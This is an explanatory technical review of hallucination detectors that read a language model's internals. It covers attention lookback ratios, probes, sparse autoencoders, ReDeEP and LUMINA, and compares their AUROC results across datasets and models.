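# Detecting hallucination from attention patterns and interpretable internal features

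## What a hallucination detector reads inside a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers call its output a hallucination when it is fluent but either wrong or unsupported by the material the model was working from. A hallucination detector is a second program that scores how likely an answer, or part of one, is to be hallucinated. Many detectors use only the finished text, while others use the numbers the model computes as it writes. Among the latter, a plain probe is a simple classifier trained on all the numbers from one place in the model, with no theory of what they mean. A mechanism-based detector uses only inputs that its designers chose because of a hypothesis about how errors arise, for example that a model misreports a document when it attends to the document too little.

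### Two kinds of hallucination

A contextual hallucination is output that the supplied document, image or audio does not support. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a news article reporting that the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A model's summary of that article contains a contextual hallucination if it says the FDA rejected the vaccine. A closed-book hallucination is a false factual answer that the model gives from memory, with no source supplied. The same taxonomy gives the example of a statement that the Parisian Tiger, an animal that never existed, was hunted to extinction in 1885.

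A contextual hallucination can be factually correct, because it is judged against the passage the model was given. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads a passage stating that Google was founded in 2001, but answers 1998. That answer is true, but it is a contextual hallucination because it contradicts the passage. Without the passage, 1998 would be the correct answer and 2001 would be a closed-book hallucination. Much of the literature uses "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" for roughly this division, but papers draw the line in different places. For instance, the taxonomy classifies a summary that adds a claim about a COVID-19 vaccine as "extrinsic". By the definition above, the claim is contextual, since the article does not support it.

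A detector built for one kind of hallucination may well miss the other, because the two have different causes. In the contextual case, the model fails to use evidence in its context, so a detector can measure attention to that evidence. This doesn't work when a user asks a question without providing any evidence. In the closed-book case, the model lacks a fact or fails to retrieve it, which often leaves it uncertain, so signs of uncertainty help. They are less useful when a model confidently misreads a document.

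Better models have not made the problem go away. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the hallucination rate of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, at 59% on its maximum effort setting. The figure needs some care. It comes from a closed-book test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. The model gets hard factual questions without documents or search tools, along with an instruction to answer only if it is confident. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the question is how much heat a short ton of coal coke yields and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu, "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. The hallucination rate is

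$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. A model with this rate that got 60 of 100 questions right would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly. The rate measures how readily a model guesses when it cannot answer correctly, and it varies widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, at 4% and 11%. The test does not measure contextual hallucination, since it never supplies a source.

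### One token's path through the model

Almost all current language models are transformers, in which a stack of layers repeatedly revises a list of numbers for each token. Suppose a model summarising the Ebola article has written "In 2019 the FDA" and now has to produce the next token. The computation at "FDA" determines whether "approved" or "rejected" follows.

The model starts by looking up a vector for each token, called the token's hidden state. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta that many detection experiments use, this vector has 4,096 entries. Each of the model's 32 layers adds the output of a set of attention heads to the hidden state, and then the output of a feed-forward block.

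An attention head moves information between tokens. From the hidden state of "FDA" it computes a query vector $q$, and from the hidden state of every token so far, including "FDA" itself, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. The attention weight that the token at position $t$ gives to the token at position $j$ depends on how well the query matches the key:

$$A_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

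where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights are shares, so they sum to 1. The head averages the value vectors using these shares, passes the average through one more matrix, and adds the result to the hidden state of "FDA". If the head gives 0.7 of its attention to the word "approved" in the article, then most of the average comes from that word.

Attention weights are the first signal a detector can use. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each layer, and each head produces its own set of weights for every token. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reduces each head's set to one number, the lookback ratio, which compares attention to the supplied text with attention to the words the model has just written. A weight by itself is limited evidence, because a head can attend to the right word and still pass on little useful information from it. *Locate,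 Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the query and key matrices determine where a head attends, while the value and output matrices determine what it passes on.

The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It computes

$$W_2\, g(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

from the hidden state $h$. The matrix $W_1$ usually expands $h$ into a much longer vector, and the function $g$ (in the original design) sets the negative entries to zero. Each entry of this longer vector is a neuron. A neuron becomes active when the hidden state matches its row of $W_1$, and it then adds its own fixed column of $W_2$ to the hidden state. Because of this pairing of a pattern with a response, many researchers regard the block as a memory in which the model looks up facts. The activations of neurons are the second signal.

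Individual neurons are hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that one neuron often responds strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. A neuron that is active during hallucinations may also be active at many other times.

Leaving out some rescaling steps, the hidden state after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum:

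$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

At any depth, the hidden state contains the starting vector plus everything the heads and feed-forward blocks have written so far. The whole hidden state is the third signal, and the usual input to a plain probe. Because it is a sum, researchers can also examine each contribution separately. According to Barez and colleagues, heads primarily move and combine information across tokens, and feed-forward blocks often transform it and retrieve facts. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) build a detector on this distinction. It scores how much the heads draw on the supplied documents and, separately, how much the feed-forward blocks add from stored knowledge.

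After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of "FDA" into one number for every token in its vocabulary and rescales these numbers into probabilities. For example, "approved" might get 0.55 and "rejected" 0.30. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again, so an early mistake becomes part of what later tokens attend to. The probabilities are the last signal a detector can read. A score computed only from the probabilities the model gives the tokens it generates, such as their average log probability over an answer, measures output confidence.

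### Probes and sparse autoencoders

To train a probe, researchers first need outputs that someone has labelled. Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat write 1,000 news summaries and answer 2,655 questions from documents, then had GPT-4o, a stronger model, mark the hallucinated passages. About half of the summaries and two thirds of the answers came out clean. On 70 summaries that people also checked, the human verdict agreed with GPT-4o's 97% of the time. Each passage then becomes a vector $v$ of internal signals with a label, and a logistic regression turns the vector into a probability:

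$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot v + b)}}$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight per signal, and $b$ is a constant. Training starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The researchers then test the classifier on passages they kept out of training. Chuang and colleagues trained this kind of classifier on lookback ratios in one experiment, making it a mechanism-based detector, and on hidden states in another, making it a plain probe. The two differ in what goes into $v$, but either will use anything that separates the two classes of examples. If most hallucinations in the training set come from one type of task, the classifier may learn to recognise that task.

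A sparse autoencoder is a response to polysemanticity. One explanation for polysemantic neurons is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions in the same space. The autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to pull the directions apart. Its encoder turns a hidden state $h$ into a much longer vector $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds the hidden state from $z$:

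$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $f$ is a function that silences weak entries. Training makes $\hat{h}$ resemble $h$ while keeping $z$ sparse, typically by minimising

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the second term adds up the sizes of the entries of $z$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily they count. Each entry of $z$ belongs to a feature, a direction in the space of hidden states, and gives the strength of that feature at that moment.

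*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) applies sparse autoencoders to Whisper, a speech-recognition model that sometimes transcribes fluent sentences from recordings of noise. These are contextual hallucinations with audio as the source. The autoencoder for Whisper's small version splits a hidden state of 768 numbers into 6,144 features, of which exactly 50 are active at a time. Training uses no hallucination labels. Researchers find the relevant features afterwards, by checking which ones are active on which inputs or by training a logistic regression on $z$. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers usually have to train a separate autoencoder for every layer and that many features may never become active. They also note that the rebuilt hidden state is only an approximation,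 so a detector that reads $z$ cannot use any information the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

### Scoring a detector

The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct output. Suppose a detector gives two hallucinations scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct outputs scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are $2 \times 3 = 6$ ways to pair a hallucination with a correct output. The hallucination at 0.9 scores higher than all three correct outputs, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. That makes five of the six pairs, an AUROC of about 0.83. (A tie would count as half a pair.) Guessing yields 0.5 on average, and a detector well below 0.5 ranks outputs backwards. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same if the first hallucination had scored 0.61 instead of 0.9. A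 high AUROC therefore doesn't determine what threshold to use, or how many false alarms to expect where hallucinations are rare.

Hajji and colleagues report detector AUROCs for the two kinds of hallucination. On closed-book questions to six open models, the best detector was semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. On passages that contradict themselves, so that no answer has proper support, the same method scored 0.47 for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, slightly worse than guessing. They attribute this to the model giving much the same answer every time when the passages are contradictory. Two measures of output confidence also scored about 0.5, while a score that combines token probabilities with attention to the input reached 0.72.

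This is good evidence that one detector can succeed where another fails. It is weaker evidence that attention to the input makes the difference, because an older version of the blended score, which uses only each token's attention to the previous token, reached 0.71. The researchers also tuned the blend on the same benchmarks they used to test it, while the rival methods needed no such tuning.

### What divides the two sides

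All of these methods need access to the model's internals. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes black-box detectors, which need only text, from grey-box detectors, which need token probabilities, and white-box detectors, which need internals such as attention weights, neurons and hidden states. White-box detection therefore requires either an open-weights model, whose parameters anyone can download, or a developer's access to a closed one. An outside customer of GPT-6.2 Astra cannot run such a detector on it, though OpenAI could. Hence nearly all the experiments use open models, most of them small by current standards. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) instead reads the hidden states of a second, "observer" model as it processes the text. This removes the need for access to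 the model that wrote the text, but the signals then reflect the observer's processing and can no longer show how the error came about.

Researchers who choose signals by mechanism expect them to detect hallucinations better and transfer more widely. Chuang and colleagues argue that attention, more than other internals, gives a measure people can interpret of how much weight the model puts on the supplied text. Sun and colleagues object that hidden states mix information from the text with information from the model's memory, so a classifier trained on them struggles to distinguish neglecting a document from relying too much on memory. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) favor attention because its patterns may contain regularities that recur across models, even if the heads that matter sit in different places, whereas a probe is tied to the model it was trained on.

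Others expect a plain probe or output confidence to work as well as mechanism-based methods. Dubanowska and colleagues argue that linear probes match the leading mechanism-based method after controlling for an incidental feature of the test data. The additive hidden state gives some reason to expect this. If a head's low attention to the document changes the answer, the change has to pass through the hidden state, where a probe might detect it even if nobody specifies which heads to examine. However, the hidden state receives only the blended values, not the attention weights themselves, and a probe with thousands of inputs and only a few thousand labelled examples can easily learn patterns unrelated to hallucination. Output confidence has the advantage of using probabilities the model already computes.

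The disagreement is over whether mechanism-based detectors outperform other detectors on the same data, whether they transfer better, and whether the features they read cause hallucination or only accompany it. A detector transfers better if it keeps more of its accuracy on tasks, datasets or models that weren't used to train or tune it. A feature that only accompanies hallucination can still be useful for detection, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees that it will accompany hallucination on a new task.

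## Attention to the supplied text as a measure of support

Measuring attention may help detect contextual hallucinations because the words of a source document can affect later words only through the attention heads. Feed-forward blocks work on one token at a time. If no head gave the document any weight while the model wrote a phrase, nothing in that phrase could come directly from the document. A detector could therefore record how much weight the heads give the document and flag the phrases where they give it little, without analyzing the meaning of either text. In practice, the weights never reach exactly zero, and a head may attend to a document for reasons unrelated to the next word, so this approach needs testing.

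### The lookback ratio

Chuang and colleagues gave the idea the form that later detectors build on. Suppose the context has $N$ tokens and the model has written $n$ tokens of its answer. For each head, they compute the average weight on a context token, $c$, the average weight on an answer token, $g$, and from these the lookback ratio:

$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} A_{t,j}, \qquad g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+n} A_{t,j}, \qquad \text{lookback ratio} = \frac{c}{c+g}$$

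If a head gives 0.4 of its attention to four context tokens and 0.6 to two answer tokens, the averages per token are 0.1 and 0.3, so the ratio is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. A head that spread its attention evenly over all six tokens would score 0.5.

If the context has 1,000 tokens, which is closer to the length of a real news article, and the head still gives them a total weight of 0.4, the average weight falls to 0.0004 and the ratio to about 0.001, although the head divides its attention between article and answer exactly as before. The ratio also changes with the length of the answer. Once the model has written 100 tokens, the same split gives 0.0004/(0.0004 + 0.006), or about 0.06. A classifier that compares long documents with short ones, or the start of an answer with its end, will therefore pick up differences unrelated to support.

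To score a passage, Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratio over the passage's tokens and feed the averages into a logistic regression. Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 heads, so it gives 1,024 averages. They choose the passages in two ways. In the easier setting, each phrase that GPT-4o marked as hallucinated is one example, and the clean examples are the text before the first such phrase, the text after the last, and whole answers without any. In the harder setting, every run of eight tokens is an example, counted as hallucinated if it overlaps a marked phrase. These sliding windows are closer to real use, where phrases aren't marked in advance.

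The summaries are of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. The questions come from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and each is paired with three documents, the second of which contains the answer. GPT-4o's labels seem slightly less reliable on the questions than on the summaries. A majority of human annotators agreed with its labels on 47 of 50 answers. The table compares the AUROC of Lookback Lens and a plain probe on the hidden states of layer 28.

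| Passages | Trained on | Tested on | Lookback Lens | Plain probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked spans | questions | questions | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| Marked spans | summaries | summaries | 0.888 | 0.833 |
| Marked spans | questions | summaries | 0.853 | 0.836 |
| Marked spans | summaries | questions | 0.820 | 0.847 |
| Sliding windows | questions | questions | 0.871 | 0.973 |
| Sliding windows | summaries | summaries | 0.853 | 0.952 |
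| Sliding windows | questions | summaries | 0.661 | 0.577 |
| Sliding windows | summaries | questions | 0.660 | 0.588 |

On marked spans, neither detector is consistently better, though the plain probe does better when trained on summaries and tested on questions. On sliding windows, the probe is far ahead on the task used for training but falls behind when the task changes. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting by the probe, which is plausible. Neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens, so memorising particular answers helps if windows from one answer land in both the training and the test half. The probe can memorise more because it has 4,096 inputs, while the other detector has 1,024.

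An AUROC of 0.66 is modest, since the detector ranks the wrong window first in about a third of pairs. It does beat a text-only entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. That model scored 0.57 on summaries and 0.62 on questions, despite training on roughly 731,000 labelled examples. Some of the higher scores on marked spans may come from length and position, because a clean span can be a whole answer while a hallucinated one is a phrase within an answer.

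The trained classifier's weights also suggest that neglect of the source only partly explains unsupported text. Some heads receive positive weights, meaning that more attention to the context predicts supported text, and others receive negative ones. When trained on questions and tested on summaries, a classifier restricted to the 100 heads with the largest weights of either sign scored 0.828, compared with 0.754 for the 100 most positive heads and 0.744 for the 100 most negative. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that the heads with negative weights keep an answer self-consistent, and so need to attend to what the model has already written.

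*What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a similar ratio, the share of a head's attention that goes to earlier tokens, on two datasets. On CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries, the ratio was higher and steadier in factual output than in hallucinated output. On HaluEval, which the paper used to study factual errors, the ratios for factual and hallucinated output overlapped. This pattern is consistent with the ratio measuring use of a source rather than error in general. However, HaluEval's hallucinated examples were written by GPT-3.5 on instruction, and Chuang and colleagues avoided the dataset because a classifier might learn to recognise who wrote a text. The two datasets therefore differ in more than the kind of hallucination.

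### Guided decoding

A detector that scores short windows can also help choose what the model writes. Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat sample eight possible continuations of eight tokens each, kept the one that Lookback Lens scored as most likely to be supported, and repeated this until the answer was complete. The method cannot work one token at a time, because the attention weights computed at a word do not depend on the word that follows. For example, the weights at "FDA" are the same whether the next word is "approved" or "rejected", and differences appear only after the new word has been added to the text.

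The researchers trained Lookback Lens on CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries, then used it to guide the model as it summarised 1,000 articles from XSum, another news dataset. The share of summaries without hallucinations rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 74.2%. When a plain probe chose among the eight sampled candidates instead, the XSum score was 48.9%, so sampling does not by itself explain the gain. The large entailment model did about as well as Lookback Lens, at 59.0%.

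These figures come from single runs, and the gain depends on the settings. With four-token continuations, XSum reached only 53.2%. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and graded the XSum summaries, so some of the improvement could reflect biases in its judgments, though human reviewers rarely disagreed with it. Guided decoding is also slow, because the model generates eight continuations for every one it keeps, and it cannot help when all eight contain an error.

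### Correcting for length and prompt

In *AggTruth*, Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) remove the effect of document length by adding up the weights that a head gives to the supplied passage, without dividing by the passage's length. For the head in the example above, the sum is 0.4 whether the passage has four tokens or 1,000. The sum excludes the instructions and the question, which Lookback Lens counts as context. It can still fall as an answer grows, because attention is spread over more tokens, so they propose giving the classifier an extra input, the passage's share of all the tokens at that point.

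Matys and colleagues also use different weights to describe a word. For "approved", they use the weights the model computes one step later, once "approved" is in the text, because the weights at "FDA" do not depend on the word that follows. Besides the sum, they test three ways to turn a head's weights into a number: the entropy of its attention over the passage, its similarity to the other heads in its layer, and its distance from the layer's average pattern.

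Tests by Matys and colleagues on Llama-2-7B-Chat raise doubts about how robust the lookback ratio is. They retrained Lookback Lens on summaries, using the original code but their own prompt, then tested it on questions. It scored 0.52 on both HotpotQA and Natural Questions, close to guessing, while the original paper had reported 0.66 for transfer from summaries to questions. Chuang and colleagues' published classifiers scored 0.51. AggTruth's sum reached 0.72 and 0.66, and a plain probe on layer 24 reached 0.71 and 0.63. Matys and colleagues suspect that a ratio computed over the entire prompt is too sensitive to changes in the prompt.

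The evidence for AggTruth is weaker in the other direction, from questions to summaries. Its sum scored 0.67 on XSum and 0.71 on CNN and *Daily Mail*, slightly above the retrained Lookback Lens at 0.64 and 0.68. But this version of the sum used only about half of the heads, and the researchers chose the head-selection method that did best on the test sets. With all heads, the sum scored 0.58 and 0.70. Selecting heads made almost no difference from summaries to questions, so AggTruth's advantage there is more convincing.

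No single measure did best on all four models tested. Distance from the layer's average pattern worked best on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and the sum worked best on Gemma-2-9B. On Gemma, with training on questions, the sum scored 0.63 on XSum, where plain probes scored 0.56 to 0.58, and 0.61 on CNN and *Daily Mail*, where the probes scored 0.61 to 0.64. When trained on summaries and tested on questions, the probes scored between 0.32 and 0.61 depending on the layer and dataset, and several did worse than guessing.

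Matys and colleagues also provide the most direct test of the basic hypothesis. On most of their datasets and models, heads gave the passage more total attention in supported text than in hallucinated text. They found that the heads' values are strongly correlated with one another. With such data, a logistic regression can give one head a negative weight just to offset another that carries nearly the same information. The heads with negative weights in Lookback Lens may therefore have no special role in keeping answers consistent.

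FlashAttention, a common way to speed up transformers, is a practical obstacle to all these methods. It computes the result of attention without making the full set of weights available, so a detector that needs those weights has to give up the speedup.

### Blending attention with token probabilities

The comparison of contextual and closed-book hallucination by Hajji and colleagues puts attention to the input inside a score that needs no labelled examples. The score builds on RAUQ, an earlier method that gives each token a confidence $c_t$ by mixing its own probability $p_t$ with the confidence of the token before:

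$$c_t = \alpha\, p_t + (1-\alpha)\, a_t\, c_{t-1}$$

In the original, $a_t$ is the attention weight that one selected head per layer gives to the previous token. A layer's uncertainty is the average of $-\log c_t$ over the answer, and the final score is the highest uncertainty of any layer. Hajji and colleagues replace $a_t$ with the average weight on all input tokens. They reason that a model that does not attend to the input is probably relying on what it learned in training.

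Across all the datasets combined, the best of these blends have a small lead. For Llama-3.1-8B, they reach about 0.80, against 0.77 for semantic entropy, which needs ten sampled answers while the blend needs one. The gap described earlier, between the version with input attention and output confidence on passages that contradict themselves, is larger.

Attention to the input probably did not produce that gap. The average attention over $m$ input tokens can be at most $1/m$, so with 300 input tokens $a_t$ never exceeds 0.0034. Unless the model gave a token a very low probability, $c_t$ is then almost exactly $\alpha p_t$, and the score is close to ordinary output confidence. A version that averages over all earlier tokens, including the answer's own, scored the same to four decimal places, which Hajji and colleagues attribute to the small size of the averages. The gain over output confidence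 probably comes from another part of the formula, such as how it treats an answer's first token.

### Marking individual words

Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, try to mark the exact words that are hallucinated. They pass the prompt, the source and the finished answer through a second model and read only the attention among the answer's own tokens. For each token and each head, they compute three numbers:

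- the average attention the token receives from later tokens, with a correction for its position
- how evenly that attention is spread over the later tokens
- how evenly the token spreads its own attention over earlier ones

The idea is that an unreliable word will tend to receive little attention from later words, or receive it only from a few neighbours in the same invented phrase. With Llama-3-8B as the second model, the method produces 3,072 numbers per token. A small transformer turns these numbers into labels, and a final layer favours unbroken runs of hallucinated words.

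Ogasa and Arase train and test their detector on RAGTruth, a collection of 18,000 answers that six models wrote from supplied documents, in which people marked the hallucinated spans. One of the documents, a news article, reports that American national parks will be free on one Saturday and Sunday during a week of events. A model's summary gave the free days as "April 18-19 and 25-26", adding a second weekend. The detector marked exactly those words, while a language model that Ogasa and Arase had fine-tuned for the task marked nothing.

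Detectors are scored by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of marked tokens that are hallucinated and the share of hallucinated tokens that are marked, so a high score requires both to be high. The attention detector scored higher than the fine-tuned model on texts written from structured data (55.3 to 50.4 out of 100) and on summaries (42.7 to 41.6), but lower on question answering (56.3 to 59.7). Lookback Lens scored 20.5 on question answering and almost zero on the other two tasks, because it labelled nearly every token as not hallucinated.

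Despite that failure, the detector could still rank tokens fairly well. F1 depends on the threshold for classifying a token as hallucinated, and a logistic regression trained on mostly clean tokens will rarely give a score above the usual threshold of 0.5. Matys and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the rarer class more weight in training. Ogasa and Arase also use a much larger classifier, which can take neighbouring tokens into account.

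The detector never measures attention to the source, and adding the lookback ratio to its inputs brought no improvement, so attention patterns can evidently reveal hallucinations without showing neglect of the document. The errors it catches vary by task. In summaries, it found 47% of the tokens in plainly invented information but only 16% of those in plain contradictions. In text written from structured data, it found 51% and 65%, respectively.

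### Weight and information

All these detectors treat a large weight as a sign that a head took much from a token. The usual objection is that a token's effect also depends on the vector that its weight multiplies:

$$A_{t,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

The vectors $f(x_j)$ differ in size. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to a full stop whose vector has length 0.1, and 0.2 to "approved", whose vector has length 2. The full stop contributes 0.06 and "approved" contributes 0.4, nearly seven times as much with a third of the weight. Ogasa and Arase cite a 2020 study by Kobayashi and colleagues, which found that frequent tokens often receive high weights but have small vectors. Attention weight is an even worse measure of a token's contribution if the context contains attention sinks, which draw a large share of attention whatever their meaning.

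A trained classifier can partly compensate by giving a low weight to any head whose vectors are always small, since that head's ratio will predict little. The classifier cannot correct for differences between tokens within the same head, because the ratio has already combined them.

Ogasa and Arase tested the objection by multiplying each weight by the length of its vector before computing their features. With Llama-3-8B, F1 rose from 42.7 to 44.5 on summaries and barely changed on the other two tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B, F1 fell from 41.5 to 39.9 on summaries and from 50.6 to 48.7 on questions. The objection is correct about how attention works, but this correction does not reliably improve detection. Length is also an incomplete measure of use, because a long vector may affect something other than the choice of the next word, or later layers may cancel it.

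### ReDeEP: reading against remembering

Sun and colleagues address part of this problem by checking whether the answer resembles the text the heads attended to. They also measure how much the model's stored knowledge contributes to the answer. They study cases where the supplied documents are accurate and relevant but the answer still departs from them, and they expect such answers to draw little on the documents and heavily on stored knowledge.

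To measure how much a model uses the supplied documents, Sun and colleagues look for copying heads, attention heads whose value and output matrices tend to make the model repeat a token the head attends to. If such a head attends to "approved", the model becomes more likely to write "approved". The standard test multiplies the head's matrices by those that convert tokens to vectors and back, and counts how many eigenvalues of the product are positive. Sun and colleagues rank the heads with an approximation that takes less compute.

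Each chosen head receives an external context score for each new token. The score is the cosine similarity between the new token's final-layer hidden state and the average final-layer hidden state of the 10% of document tokens to which the head gives the most weight. It is high when the model writes something close in meaning to what the head attended to, and low when the head attends to the wrong place or the content it attended to does not reach the output.

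The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward block changes the model's prediction. Sun and colleagues compute it with the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from an earlier layer into probabilities using the model's last step. They apply the lens just before and just after the block and take the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the two sets of probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical. For example, if a block lowers the probability of "approved" from 0.6 to 0.3, raises that of "rejected" from 0.3 to 0.6, and leaves the rest unchanged, the divergence is about 0.05 in natural-log units. Sun and colleagues assume that such changes come from stored knowledge, and they count only the blocks whose scores correlate with hallucination, which are mostly in later layers.

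ReDeEP subtracts one kind of score from the other:

$$H_t = \alpha \sum_{l \in F} P_t^{\,l} \;-\; \beta \sum_{(l,h) \in C} E_t^{\,l,h}$$

$P$ is the parametric knowledge score, $E$ is the external context score, $F$ is the chosen set of blocks and $C$ is the chosen set of copying heads. An answer's score is the average of $H_t$ over its tokens. A second version works on chunks of text. It pairs each chunk of the answer with the document chunk it attends to most, then compares the two using a separate embedding model, which turns a text into a vector that represents its meaning.

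Before building the detector, Sun and colleagues checked both scores on RAGTruth answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the external context score was higher on average for truthful answers than for hallucinated ones. Heads with a larger gap tended to be better at copying, with a correlation of 0.41. Parametric knowledge scores in the later layers were higher for hallucinated answers.

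The table shows their AUROCs on RAGTruth and on Dolly (AC), a smaller set of tasks with accurate documents. The best rival is the highest-scoring of the other methods, including the plain probe.

| Dataset | Model | ReDeEP, tokens | ReDeEP, chunks | Best rival | Plain probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Llama-2-7B | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.729 | 0.704 |
| RAGTruth | Llama-2-13B | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.803 |
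| RAGTruth | Llama-3-8B | 0.752 | 0.729 | 0.709 | 0.709 |
| Dolly (AC) | Llama-2-7B | 0.688 | 0.795 | 0.711 | 0.537 |
| Dolly (AC) | Llama-2-13B | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.721 | 0.605 |
| Dolly (AC) | Llama-3-8B | 0.670 | 0.735 | 0.704 | 0.502 |

On RAGTruth, the method's lead over the best competing method is small, and Dubanowska and colleagues later disputed its lead over plain probes. On Dolly (AC), only the chunk version has a large lead. The token version scores below the best competing method on two of the three models and ties with it on the other. Because the chunk version uses a separate embedding model to compare texts, much of its advantage may come from that comparison rather than from the language model's internals.

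External context contributes more to ReDeEP's score than parametric knowledge does. On RAGTruth with Llama-2-7B, the token version scored 0.723 with external context alone, 0.695 with parametric knowledge alone and 0.733 with both. ReDeEP also needs separate settings for each model and dataset, using one to eleven copying heads and one to 30 feed-forward blocks. The 30 are for Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, so its "knowledge" blocks are nearly all the feed-forward blocks in the model.

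Sun and colleagues also tested whether contextual hallucinations occur because the model attends to the wrong passage. They split the document for each hallucinated answer from Llama-2-7B-Chat into passages, found the passage with the highest attention during the hallucinated phrase, and asked GPT-4o whether that passage revealed the conflict between the answer and the document. It did in 77.5% of cases. They conclude that the model usually attends to the right place and then loses the information on the way to the output. A detector that looks only for attention to the wrong passage would therefore miss most of these errors. The result is consistent with the finding that total attention to a document is lower during hallucinations, because even the passage with the most attention may receive little.

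### LUMINA: changing the document

Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) object in *LUMINA* that Sun and colleagues linked their scores to hallucination without showing that the scores measure the model's use of documents or memory. To measure use of the documents, Yeh, Li and Mallick run the model twice on the same question and partial answer, once with the retrieved documents and once with random ones, and compare the probabilities for the next token. If "approved" is just as likely after an unrelated text about cooking, the model did not need the article to write it. This method avoids the problem of weights and vectors because it measures the effect on the output and uses no attention weights.

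The comparison takes the meaning of tokens into account, so a shift from "approved" to "authorised" counts for less than a shift to "rejected". Yeh and colleagues use a distance called maximum mean discrepancy. With the similarity function they chose, the formula simplifies to

$$E_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \mu_{\text{retrieved}} - \mu_{\text{random}} \rVert^2$$

where each $\mu$ is the average of all the token embeddings, scaled to length 1 and weighted by their probabilities. The result is 0 if the swap changes nothing. It is 1 if the swap moves all the probability from one token to another whose embedding is at right angles to the first.

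For memory, they measure how late in the network the model settles on its prediction:

$$I_t = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l\,\bigl(1 - \min\{p_l/p_L,\, 1\}\bigr)}{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l/H_l}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $p_L$ is the final probability of the most likely token, $p_l$ is the probability the logit lens gives that token at layer $l$, and $H_l$ is the entropy of the prediction at that layer. If the token becomes likely only in the last few layers, the score is high. The hallucination score is $(I_t - E_t)/2$, computed without selecting heads or layers.

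To validate the scores, Yeh and colleagues tested four predictions on four models. Two of these were that the document-use score should be higher, and the memory score lower, when the model has documents than when it has none. All four predictions held, with $p$ below 0.001. However, each test used more than 65,000 tokens, so even a slight difference would be statistically significant, and other quantities could satisfy the same predictions. The memory score is the less reliable of the two because a late change in the model's prediction may come from an attention head that brings in information from the document, and the formula does not separate this from stored knowledge.

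The next table gives their AUROCs on RAGTruth and on HalluRAG, a set of questions with retrieved documents. The last column is length-normalised entropy, an uncertainty score based on token probabilities.

| Dataset | Model | ReDeEP | LUMINA | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Llama-2-7B | 0.727 | 0.765 | 0.696 |
| RAGTruth | Llama-2-13B | 0.806 | 0.857 | 0.768 |
| RAGTruth | Llama-3-8B | 0.750 | 0.745 | 0.707 |
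| RAGTruth | Mistral-7B | 0.762 | 0.769 | 0.761 |
| HalluRAG | Llama-2-7B | 0.677 | 0.915 | 0.910 |
| HalluRAG | Llama-2-13B | 0.765 | 0.917 | 0.783 |
| HalluRAG | Mistral-7B | 0.787 | 0.990 | 0.919 |

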